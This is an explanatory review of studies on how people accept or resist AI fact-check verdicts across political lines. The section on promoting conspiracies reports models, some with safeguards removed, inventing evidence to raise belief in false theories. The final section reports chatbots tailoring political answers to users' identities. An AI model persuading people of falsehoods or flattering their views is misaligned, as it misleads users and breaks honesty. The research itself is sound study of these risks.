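DeVerna and colleagues measured how well people told true headlines from false ones by subtracting the percentage of false headlines people believed from the percentage of true headlines they believed. Human fact-checks raised this difference by 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's answers did not raise it. The human fact-checks worked mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT rarely confirmed true headlines, so it had little chance to do the same.

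People who saw the chatbot's answers were 13 percentage points less likely to believe the true headlines it had called false, and 9 points more likely to believe the false ones it was unsure about. Whether a headline suited their politics made little difference to these results.

ChatGPT 3.5 could not search the web, and its score doesn't measure how well chatbots check facts today. The experiment is still useful because it shows what happens when people listen to a source that doesn't have the answer.

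### Two chatbots with opposite politics

He and colleagues built two much better fact-checkers, both GPT-5.1 chatbots with web search, and made them visibly partisan. One could search only left-leaning news outlets and the other only right-leaning ones, and the researchers instructed each to express its side's principles. They did not tell participants that the chatbots leaned left or right. But participants saw examples of each chatbot's sources, such as The Guardian and MSNBC or Fox News and Breitbart, and a blue or red badge marked the political side of every citation. Most participants noticed which way each chatbot leaned.

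Both chatbots also had to cite one or two fact-checking sources where possible, which helped keep them accurate. They correctly labelled 80–91% of true headlines and 85–91% of false ones, and the right-leaning chatbot was slightly less accurate.

In the first study, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight recent political headlines, then checked four with one chatbot and four with the other. In the second, 293 people checked all eight with a chatbot they chose, usually one from their own political side. The table shows the average change in trust on the five-point scale.

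| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

These changes are large for a scale whose ends are only four points apart. Everyone used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show how far ratings would have drifted without one. But drift can't explain why trust in true headlines rose by about a point after a "True" verdict and fell by about a point after a "False" one. The headlines that the chatbots got wrong may have been unusual, though it's hard to see how that alone could reverse the direction of the change.

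### When the chatbot's politics mattered

To find out whether partisanship weakened these effects, He and colleagues calculated two distances for every rating. Participants placed themselves and each chatbot on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. A separate group of 356 people had rated how good each headline would be for Democrats or Republicans if it were true, and the researchers converted those ratings to the same seven-point scale. Then:

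Bot distance = |user's position − where the user placed the chatbot|

Headline distance = |user's position − headline's position|

Someone who is slightly liberal and thinks the chatbot is moderate has a bot distance of 1. The researchers ran a regression using the chatbot's verdict, the two distances, and the product of the distances to predict the change in trust. They included the product to test whether the chatbot's politics matter more for some headlines than for others. They analysed true and false headlines separately, and allowed for some people changing their ratings more than others.

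For true headlines in the first study, the coefficient was 0.099 for bot distance and −0.051 for the product. Each further step between user and chatbot therefore changed the effect on trust by:

0.099 − 0.051 × headline distance

When a headline matched the user's own political position, each step between the chatbot's politics and the user's made the chatbot very slightly more effective (+0.10). When the headline was two steps from the user, the chatbot's politics made no difference. When the headline was four steps away, each step between the chatbot and the user reduced the gain in trust by about 0.10 points, so a chatbot four steps away would raise trust by about 0.4 points less than one at the user's own position.

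The straight-line formula is only a rough guide. When the researchers sorted the chatbots into close, middling and distant groups, the only significant difference was that middling chatbots raised trust in politically distant true headlines more than distant ones did. For example, a chatbot that confirmed a true story that helps Republicans would raise a strong liberal's trust in it less if the chatbot seemed conservative rather than moderate.

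This is sensible if people expect a conservative chatbot to confirm such stories whether they are true or not. By the same logic, a conservative chatbot should be especially convincing when it calls a pro-Republican story false, as the Republican senator was when he denied the "death panel" rumour. But the study by He and colleagues found that the chatbot's perceived politics made no detectable difference for false headlines.

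Zhu and colleagues did find a similar effect when AI verdicts cited a source from the user's own side. The results may differ because both of He's chatbots could also cite fact-checking sites, which gave users a reason to believe a "False" verdict whatever they thought of Breitbart or MSNBC. Even in Zhu's experiment, citing a friendly source helped only against stories that suited the user's politics.

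One result from He's second study is a poor basis for any conclusion about selective acceptance. The researchers write that trust fell less for false headlines that suited the user's politics, which would suggest selective acceptance. However, they report a coefficient of +0.157 for headline distance, which by their own definitions seems to mean that trust fell less for headlines that went against the user's politics. That would be unsurprising, because people probably trusted those headlines less to begin with, so trust had less room to fall.

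Both conservatives and liberals judged headlines more accurately after correct verdicts. Conservatives still had somewhat less trust than liberals in true headlines that had needed a fact-check, but they had also started with less. He and colleagues suggest that some conservatives may have distrusted the fact-checking sites that the chatbots cited.

### A percentage without an explanation

Manghi's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Ideological Bias* reports a less encouraging result from an experiment at Luiss, a university in Rome. Manghi paid 76 participants to judge whether 30 short news items were true. Each of the last ten came with a sentence giving the probability that it was true according to an AI. The AI was Grok, but participants did not know that or how accurate it was, and they could not ask it for reasons.

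Participants got 82% of the first ten items right, 84% of the second ten, and 80% of the ten shown with Grok's estimates. These differences could easily be due to chance. Participants also rejected more true items when they saw the estimates (12.3% of all answers) than in the previous ten (8.3%), but that change fell just short of statistical significance.

The estimates didn't make participants' mistakes any less political. Manghi scored each item from −1 to 1 for each participant, by how strongly the person's politics favoured the wrong answer. For someone with the most extreme views on an issue, a score of 1 rather than −1 raised the chance of a mistake by about 13 percentage points in the first ten items and by about 30 in the last ten.

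It's unclear whether Grok's estimates made people more partisan, because everyone saw the three sets in the same order and each set had different items. In the last set, 36% of the items were about LGBT rights, compared with 18% in the first and 7% in the second, and participants' views varied more on this topic than on the others. Manghi adjusted for differences in topic difficulty, but this wouldn't remove the problem if politics affects people's judgments of news about LGBT rights more than their judgments of other news.

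Participants of all political leanings made many more mistakes when Grok gave a probability between 35% and 65%. Those items may have been hard for both people and Grok. An estimate near 50% may also give people little reason to change their minds. The chatbots in He's study gave a definite verdict, an explanation and links to sources, which may be why people followed them so much more readily.

Telling people how accurate the system is might also help. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026) showed people a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had led to Kentucky's lowest rate of violent crime in 50 years, then a correction labelled as coming from an automated fact-checker. After the correction, people whose views on guns fitted the claim still believed it more than others did. This gap was smaller when participants had read that the fact-checker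 was 97% accurate than when they had read that it was 67% accurate, which suggests that people pay attention to how often a source is right. The researchers had written the correction themselves, and they measured only final belief, so the gap doesn't show that anyone refused to change their mind.

Not every study found this. In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 149 American students use ChatGPT to check information about flu vaccination and climate change, including common myths. Students who had read that ChatGPT was highly credible responded no differently from those who had read that it was not. On a seven-point scale, average agreement with misconceptions about flu vaccines fell from 2.93 to 2.43. Agreement with misconceptions about climate change stayed at 2.20, perhaps because few students held them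 at the start. The study had no comparison group that didn't use ChatGPT, so some of the improvement on flu vaccines may have come from answering the same questions twice.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Most of these participants judged headlines that a researcher had picked and that many had probably never thought about before. Conspiracy theories are a harder test because people can be attached to them. In 2024 the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with a chatbot could substantially and lastingly reduce people's belief in a conspiracy theory.

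In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran experiments within days of two shootings, the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Chatbots couldn't draw on decades of published evidence about these events, as they can for the assassination of John F. Kennedy. The researchers recruited 472 and 1,042 Americans, respectively, who suspected a conspiracy, and randomly assigned them to discuss it with a chatbot that tried to change their minds, read a list of the known facts, or talk to a chatbot about something else.

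In both experiments, the conversations lowered people's belief in their own theories by about 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with the unrelated chat. They lowered it more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 points in the experiment after the Trump shooting and 6.5 points in the one after Kirk's death. Republicans believed the theories more strongly at the start, but there was no reliable evidence that the chatbot was more or less effective with them. In the Kirk experiment, the chatbot worked somewhat better on people who had been surer of their theory.

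The chatbot had almost no facts about the man who shot at Trump, so it cited less evidence than in conversations about older theories. Instead, it spent more time urging caution while little was known, asking people what would change their minds, and pointing them to credible sources. The conversations about Kirk, where more information was available, looked more like those about older theories.

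It is unclear how long the effect of these newer conversations lasts. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found another gunman on his property. People who had talked to the debunking chatbot about the first incident were less likely to think that the truth about the second would stay hidden. After the Kirk experiment, Costello and colleagues asked about a shooting at a church in Michigan and found no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about it, though the same people scored about 3 points lower for conspiracy beliefs in general. Neither follow-up asked about the original conspiracy theories, so they don't show whether people went back to their old beliefs.

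According to Costello and colleagues, earlier research found that these conversations still work when people think they are talking to a human expert, and that facts and evidence are key to their effect. If users gave in because they thought a machine must be neutral, the conversations should work less well in that case. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that their chatbots worked despite people perceiving them as AI. So a chatbot's apparent neutrality may matter much less once it can give people good reasons.

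### Talking people into them

A chatbot that can argue well for a true conclusion may also be able to argue well for a false one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to talk to a model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

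In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. The second used the ordinary version, and the third added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. In the fourth, participants talked to one of four newer models with their usual safeguards. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
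|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Unlike the other three newer models, GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was told to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

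Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut the misleading effect by about two-thirds and left the debunking effect almost unchanged. Part of the drop occurred because GPT-4o, when it had to be truthful, often argued against the theory it was told to support. But even when it argued for the theory, it was less persuasive than it was without the instruction. It still misled some people by using true facts out of context.

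Debunking had other advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points after a debunking conversation, compared with 7% after one that promoted the theory. When a second chatbot then corrected GPT-4o's false claims, belief dropped to about 6 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, debunking strongly changed what people said they would post on social media, while promoting the theories had much less effect.

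Users preferred the models that misled them. In the first experiment, people rated the strength of the model's arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it promoted the theory and 3.84 when it debunked it. They also found the promoting model more informative and more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. The second experiment had similar results, although the difference in trust was only marginally significant. In both experiments, people thought the two versions were about equally unbiased.

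Prior beliefs can't explain much of this preference. Under the earlier assumptions, where a chatbot is either right 90% of the time or no better than a coin toss, someone who is 55% sure of a claim should put the chance that the chatbot is the accurate kind at 52% if it agrees and 48% if it disagrees. But the two versions also made different arguments. A model that can invent evidence can offer more arguments that people haven't heard. And Costello and colleagues point out that people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunking model had to challenge their judgement.

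### What is left of the strict claim

These experiments are evidence against the strict claim that people accept AI verdicts only when they agree with them. People who suspected a conspiracy moved toward the view of a chatbot that told them there was none. In He's experiments, users' trust followed the verdicts of a chatbot from the other side.

The evidence is less helpful on the weak claim. The averages reported by He combine welcome and unwelcome verdicts, so they don't show the difference between the two. The regression suggests that the difference is small, except perhaps when a chatbot that seems hostile confirms a story that users would rather not believe. Participants in Costello's four experiments started out unsure, so the experiments are good for comparing the effects of true and false arguments but of little use for comparing welcome and unwelcome ones. Manghi found the clearest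 signs of political bias, but only in people's final answers, which could reflect what they believed before they saw Grok's estimate.

These experiments also made it easy for participants to accept the chatbot's verdict. Most participants didn't choose the claims they checked, nobody was watching them, and they usually gave their second rating right after the answer. People may concede less readily when they ask a chatbot to settle an argument with a relative.

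### Accepting verdicts that are wrong

Following wrong verdicts is at least as serious a problem as rejecting right ones, because someone who accepts a wrong verdict can lose a true belief, while someone who ignores a right one is no worse informed than before they asked. People who suspect users of dismissing unwelcome verdicts assume that the verdicts are right and that accepting them would be an improvement. An experiment that measures only how far people move toward a chatbot's answer would count both gaining a true belief and losing one as acceptance.

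In He's experiments, correct verdicts changed users' trust in headlines more than incorrect ones did, but only when the chatbot said "True". A correct "True" raised trust by about one point and an incorrect one by less than half a point, even though false headlines started with less trust and so had more room to rise. An incorrect "False" lowered trust by about a point, slightly more than a correct one did, perhaps because true headlines had further to fall.

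Even if users are equally willing to listen to a chatbot, how much they benefit depends on how accurate it is. If it confirmed 85% of true headlines and wrongly called the rest false, average trust in true headlines would rise by 0.65 points, based on the changes in trust from He's first study. If it did as badly as ChatGPT 3.5, which confirmed 15%, rejected 20% and gave no clear verdict on 65%, trust would fall by 0.46 points. With the second study's figures, trust in the ChatGPT 3.5 example would instead rise by 0.08 points, because "Unverifiable" had a different effect in that study.

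Chatbots outside the laboratory still make such mistakes. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) describes a study that compared Grok and Perplexity with Community Notes, the system on X in which users add notes to misleading posts. The two chatbots rated as true 21–28% of the posts that Community Notes deemed misleading. The notes can also be wrong, so some of these disagreements may not be chatbot errors. Glauser also mentions that Grok made several errors about breaking news, including wrongly blaming a transgender pilot for a helicopter crash.

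A chatbot can also give many people the same wrong verdict. In a study by He and colleagues, chatbots were highly consistent when different users asked about the same headline. Ten friends who check a rumour separately could therefore all get the same wrong answer and take their agreement as confirmation.

Trusting AI more doesn't solve this. In Costello's four experiments, people who trusted AI moved further in whichever direction the model pushed them, while frequent users of AI were harder to move. Political views were not reliably connected with how far people moved. Users need some way to tell good verdicts from bad ones. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 208 people used an AI fact-checker, and concludes that access to the evidence behind its answers had a powerful effect on their decisions.

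### What newer models may change

Some of the models named here were already old when the results came out, and developers have since replaced all of them. ChatGPT 3.5 confirmed 15% of true headlines, while He's chatbots confirmed more than 80%. Some of that improvement came from web search and the instruction to cite fact-checkers, so a newer model without them might not do as well.

If chatbots become more accurate, users will benefit more from their willingness to accept unwelcome verdicts. But they may also become less likely to notice the remaining mistakes, because people who have seen a chatbot be right a hundred times have little reason to check the next answer.

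Newer chatbots will not necessarily be harder to misuse either. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, all newer than GPT-4o, raised belief in conspiracy theories by more than the ordinary GPT-4o had. GPT-5.2, from the same generation, mostly refused to do so. Costello and colleagues conclude that a model will not reliably favour the truth unless its developer designs it to.

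## When users think the AI takes a side, 2025 to 2026

An AI's apparent neutrality can make unwelcome verdicts easier to accept only if users believe the AI is neutral. In 2025 Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked Americans to judge the political slant of AI answers. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports that 10,007 people compared anonymous answers head to head and made 180,126 judgements of their slant, covering 24 models and 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views.

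*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that people from both parties thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker slant in the models of seven. OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted, four times as much as Google's. The models of Elon Musk's xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers, seemed the second most slanted.

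The hostile media effect, seen in the complaints of the pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students in 1985, could explain the Republicans' ratings but not the Democrats'. It should have made Democrats see a slant toward Republicans, but they saw a slant toward their own party. The companies' reputations can't explain the result either, because nobody knew which model had written which answer.

Hall describes a later round of the research, on models released by late summer 2025, in *AI's Political Architecture*. This time people rated Grok as the furthest left, and Google's Gemini was the only major model that did not seem noticeably left-leaning. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models.

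### Neutral answers to questions about values

One of the 30 questions was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall caution that most of their topics, like this one, involve trade-offs between values that facts can't settle. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how people would see a verdict on a factual claim, such as the one about insurance premiums.

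The three researchers also instructed models to be neutral. On the death penalty, a Google model then gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded there was no consensus. People found such answers less biased and better, and said they were more likely to trust them and consider using the model. The instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans. In the later round, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted.

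This is encouraging, but it is harder to apply to fact-checks. If the premium claim is false, a chatbot that presents two sides gives a worse answer, even if it sounds fair. Hall told Harrison that what users think is neutral may not be correct, and that users might see a plain statement of facts as biased. He and his colleagues planned to test that on questions with clear factual answers.

The slant users perceive also differs from the slant researchers measure in the text, which depends heavily on the questions. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to replicate a 2026 test by the *Washington Post*. The newspaper had found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43.3% of its answers. The replication got 38.0% with the same method, 16.7% without the word limit, and 9.3% without any of the newspaper's general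 instructions to the model. It got 0% after also dropping questions on which fewer than 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. Users who hear about the newspaper's finding are unlikely to hear that the word limit affected it.

### A warning just before the conversation

By then politicians were giving users reasons to suspect AI of bias. Trump called AI "woke" and issued an order against "woke AI" in government, while some Democrats argued that AI reproduces racial and gender biases. But DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) report in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* that most people in their control group had no strong opinion about the political bias of chatbots. The researchers could therefore make randomly chosen participants suspicious and measure the effect.

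Their experiment, in December 2025 and January 2026, included 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that mainstream economists reject:

- The government should cut spending when money is tight, as a household must.
- Rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing.
- Every job an immigrant takes is one less for a US citizen.
- Trade deficits destroy factories and jobs.
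- Tax cuts pay for themselves.
- Buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

Some people agree with almost any survey statement, so DiGiuseppe and Robison made participants choose between each of these statements and the economists' view. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed with their choice, from 0 to 4. For each participant, the researchers randomly picked one misconception that the person held at least moderately, and ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) tried to talk them out of it over three rounds of conversation. The researchers told it to be as persuasive as possible without making anything up.

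Before the conversation, each participant randomly got one of four introductions:

| Introduction | Change in agreement with the misconception | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.20 | |
| General warning that AI can be biased despite efforts to balance it | About the same | Almost none |
| Warning that ChatGPT's training data favours the other party's side | −0.93 | 23% |
| The same warning, plus signs that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, supports the other party | −0.86 | 28% |

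Republicans and Democrats each saw accurate information about Altman that could alarm them. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and they saw a photo of him with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photo of him with Trump.

The 95% confidence interval for the 28% loss is 16% to 40%. Complete reversals, in which people stopped agreeing with the misconception or switched to the economists' view, fell from 34.4% without a warning to 22.1% with the strongest warning. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, but Republicans who saw no warning were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them.

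### What the remaining 72% implies

People who had just read that ChatGPT and OpenAI's CEO favoured the other party still shifted their beliefs 72% as far as people who had read nothing. More than a fifth gave up the misconception completely. This is strong evidence against the strict claim, because A_u stayed well above zero even though the experiment gave people both an unwelcome verdict and a reason to dismiss it. The experiment can't test the weak claim, because ChatGPT never told anyone that a belief they held was right.

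The true loss may be somewhat larger than 28%. Everyone started with at least moderate agreement, so some of the movement may be drift toward milder answers. All four groups talked to ChatGPT about their misconception, so this drift can't be separated from the effect of the conversation. If drift accounted for 0.2 points in every group, the conversation itself moved people by 1.00 points without a warning and by 0.66 with the strongest warning, a loss of 34%.

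The scale has a similar problem because anyone who switched to the economists' statement scored 0, however strongly they now agreed with it. Complete reversals were more common among people who saw no warning, so the scale probably understates movement more in that group.

An average loss of 28% could mean that everyone discounted the chatbot a little, or that about a quarter of people stopped listening to it and the rest responded as usual. In the second case, the strict claim might be true of a minority.

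It's hard to say how large the loss would be outside the experiment. The warning was a single short text, and about a fifth of participants couldn't correctly say afterwards what bias, if any, the researchers had mentioned. People who have heard for years from politicians they trust that AI is against them might discount it more, while people who have used ChatGPT successfully every day might ignore the warning.

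The conversations may also be more persuasive in experiments than in ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment that supports this possibility. However, the experiment tested covert persuasion on political views, so it is weak evidence about verdicts that users ask for.

### Motive or lower reliability?

A fair-minded user could easily show a loss of this size. In the earlier example, a Democrat who was 80% sure of the premium claim dropped to 31% when a chatbot they thought right 90% of the time called it false. That drop would shrink by 28% if the Democrat suspected that the chatbot would call a true claim of this kind false 18% of the time instead of 10%. Reading that the chatbot's training data leans toward the other party might reasonably raise suspicion that much.

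DiGiuseppe and Robison think motivated reasoning fits better, because of what people wrote to ChatGPT. They had a language model read the transcripts in pairs and judge which participant argued more and, separately, which was more dismissive. Each transcript was compared about 30 times on each question. After the strongest warning, people wrote more and argued more, but weren't clearly more dismissive.

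Someone who had dismissed the chatbot would have had little reason to argue with it. These participants behaved more like Taber and Lodge's students, who wrote more about arguments they disliked. But a person who wants the right answer and suspects the source is slanted might also ask harder questions, so the transcripts don't rule out an honest attempt to test the chatbot.

The general warning had almost no effect, perhaps because people need a partisan reason before they resist. Harrison mentions that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already carry a notice that they can make mistakes, so people may also have learned nothing new from the warning.

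DiGiuseppe and Robison found that the loss was not significantly different among strong partisans or among people who most disliked the other party. This counts against hostility to the other party as the cause, since hostility should have made the loss greatest in those groups. The loss also did not differ significantly by how much people trusted AI or how much they said they knew about the topic.

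A better test looks at which side each correction helps. A Republican who supports rent control might be warned that ChatGPT leans left, then find it arguing against rent control. A Bayesian should find that argument more persuasive because it goes against the chatbot's supposed bias, just as readers were more persuaded when a Republican senator denied the "death panel" rumour. But DiGiuseppe and Robison report that the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not the misconception fitted the person's party. That looks more like general hostility to the chatbot than careful discounting for bias.

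The comparison is rough. The researchers counted Republicans who worry about trade deficits as disagreeing with their party, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's tariffs. They also had no group who read that ChatGPT favoured their own party. A Bayesian who believed that should find its unwelcome verdicts more convincing than usual, so adding such a group could have separated the two explanations more cleanly. Motive probably explains part of the loss, but how much is unknown.

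People who were warned also rated ChatGPT as less persuasive (*d* = −0.31) and were less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (*d* = −0.20). Their general trust in AI chatbots fell less (*d* = −0.10). The drop in willingness may matter most in the long run, because people who stop asking AI to challenge their opinions won't get its verdicts.

### Grok, Perplexity and the effect of a name

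Users on X had already begun to divide by party. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analysed 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, which made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. The lower count that Wack and Warren cite probably comes from an earlier version of the paper. Indicator's *Grok is this true?* reports that the question in its title was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X integrated it.

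People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts by Republicans than by Democrats. Both chatbots were more likely to rate posts from Republican accounts as inaccurate.

Republicans who turned to Grok therefore didn't get lenient fact-checks of their own side. Around the same time, people who saw Grok's answers without its name thought the answers leaned further left than any other model's. Republicans may have been choosing Grok for its reputation or its owner, and some must have been surprised by its answers. That would explain why the Trump supporters in Gizmodo's article were disappointed.

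Renault and colleagues then ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Fact-checks from the chatbots made beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When participants knew which model had written the fact-check, their reactions split by party for Grok but not for Perplexity.

This result complicates the earlier research on AI labels, most of which named no particular AI. Grok's name brings to mind Musk and his politics as well as machines in general. If people come to see chatbots as they see newspapers, each chatbot's reputation will matter more than the general belief that machines are neutral.

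Perplexity's users leaned toward one party too, but its name didn't divide people, perhaps because too few Americans had an opinion about the company. A chatbot's reputation for taking sides may depend more on who owns it and what politicians say about it than on who uses it.

A split by party could arise because Democrats discount a fact-check when they see Grok's name, because Republicans give it more weight, or both. If Republicans trust Grok more, seeing its name might even make them more likely to accept that a story they like is false. Zhu and colleagues found something similar when an AI verdict cited a source from the user's own side.

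Later versions of Grok may fit its reputation better. *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* ("Grok chooses Republicans, and OpenAI chooses Democrats"; Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a test that the research studio Convovo ran before the 2026 midterm elections. When asked to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races, Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. Convovo used the companies' developer interfaces, and the ordinary apps refused to choose. A forced choice between candidates is also a poor guide to how a model judges factual claims. But a voter who sees the headline may not distinguish the developer interfaces from the apps, or choosing a candidate from judging a factual claim.

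### Choosing a friendly fact-checker

Users who think chatbots take sides can choose one that takes their side. In the second study by He and colleagues, participants chose a chatbot after seeing examples of the news outlets each would use.

| Participants | Chose the left-leaning chatbot | Chose the right-leaning chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 88.8% | 11.2% |
| Moderates | 75.4% | 24.6% |
| Conservatives | 35.8% | 64.2% |

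Most liberals and most conservatives chose the chatbot on their own side. Three-quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, perhaps because they thought The Guardian and MSNBC were more reliable than Breitbart and Newsmax. Liberals were only 13 percentage points more likely than moderates to choose it, while conservatives were 40 points less likely. Many liberals might therefore have chosen it even if they didn't want a verdict that favored their side.

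More than a third of conservatives chose the other side's chatbot, so partisan selection was far from complete. But participants chose before seeing any verdicts and couldn't switch afterwards, whereas in real life someone who keeps getting unwelcome answers can open a different app.

People chose human fact-checkers similarly before chatbots were available. Hameleers and van der Meer (2020), in *Misinformation and polarization in a high-choice media environment*, ran two experiments with 1,117 people, who read political news that either fitted or contradicted their views. Some then had to see a fact-check that debunked the news, while others could choose or avoid one. On some issues, people tended to choose fact-checkers that confirmed their attitudes and avoid those that didn't. Seeing a fact-check lowered people's agreement with false news, even when the news fitted their views.

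Surprisingly, the freedom to choose had no effect on people's political beliefs. This is somewhat reassuring, but those experiments can't show what happens when people make the same choice repeatedly for a year.

People can also avoid unwelcome verdicts by not checking. In *Trust, Then Verify*, Walter, Edgerly and Saucier (2021) gave 236 Democrats and Republicans a mock interview with the founder of an invented group for or against gun control. The interview contained four false statements. Participants could then read a fact-check of it without knowing the verdict first, and just over half did.

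People checked interviews they disagreed with slightly more often than those they agreed with, as they might if they were looking for flaws, but the difference was not significant. A second experiment with 171 people also found no significant difference.

Walter, Edgerly and Saucier nevertheless see signs of motivated checking. People found the speaker more credible when they agreed with her, and those who found her credible were more inclined to verify what she said. The researchers therefore distinguish "informing fact-checkers", who want to find out whether a claim is true, from "affirming fact-checkers", who want to hear that they are right. The idea is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the researchers could randomly assign the interview but not how credible people found the speaker. Conscientious people, for instance, might both find speakers more credible and check more.

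Chatbots make both kinds of checking much easier. An affirming user can ask about a claim that no fact-checker has covered, and can word the question to suggest the answer they want.

### How selection brings back one-sidedness

People can accept every verdict they see, welcome or not, and still end up further apart. Suppose that Democrats and Republicans each check 100 false claims that flatter Democrats, and that every verdict moves their belief by 10 points in its direction. The Democrats use a left-leaning chatbot that wrongly confirms 30 of the claims. The Republicans use a right-leaning one that wrongly confirms only 10. (All of these numbers are invented.)

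| | Verdicts of "false" | Verdicts of "true" | Average change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 70 | 30 | −4 points |
| Republicans | 90 | 10 | −8 points |

Both groups become more accurate, but Republicans' belief in these claims falls twice as much as Democrats' does. The pattern would be reversed for false claims that flatter Republicans. The gap comes entirely from differences in which chatbots the two groups asked. Neither group accepts verdicts selectively, so an experiment that assigned the chatbots at random would correctly find no bias.

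The size of the gap depends on how often the chatbots disagree. If both had wrongly confirmed 10 of the claims, the users' choices would have made no difference. The chatbots built by He and colleagues both got most verdicts right, so choosing the friendly one did little harm.

The potential for harm was greater on X. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. Posts that people bring to two chatbots may be unusually hard to judge, but for those posts the choice of chatbot could decide what a user believed.

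Grok and Perplexity agreed with human fact-checkers at similar rates, so choosing between them wasn't simply choosing between a right answer and a wrong one. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that developers can use directly agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

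Asking a second chatbot after an unwelcome verdict has a similar effect. If each chatbot wrongly confirms 15% of false claims, and their mistakes are unrelated, a user who tries both will get at least one confirmation of a given false claim 28% of the time. This user will usually have heard "false" from the other chatbot, and may have moved a little toward that verdict, but someone who just wants support in an argument needs only one chatbot to agree.

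So far, most Americans haven't sorted themselves this way. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey conducted in February, found that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT and about a quarter used Gemini, while no more than about one in ten used Grok. But views of AI are becoming more partisan. In the same survey, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas two years earlier the parties had barely differed.

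Democrats are more wary of AI companies, but Republicans see more left-wing bias in AI answers. So people who distrust an AI company don't always think its answers are biased against them.

In another Pew survey, in October, only 8% of adults were using chatbots for election information (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). These users mainly wanted fact-checks and information about candidates.

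### One-sided answers from the same chatbot

Users who never choose a partisan chatbot may still get answers that lean their way. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested this with scripted users who were identical except for a randomly assigned political identity. Each user revealed this identity and then asked about a topic such as abortion, Catalan independence or climate change. GPT adapted its answers to users of every political identity. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude refused to take a position with most users, and Google's Gemma refused with almost all.

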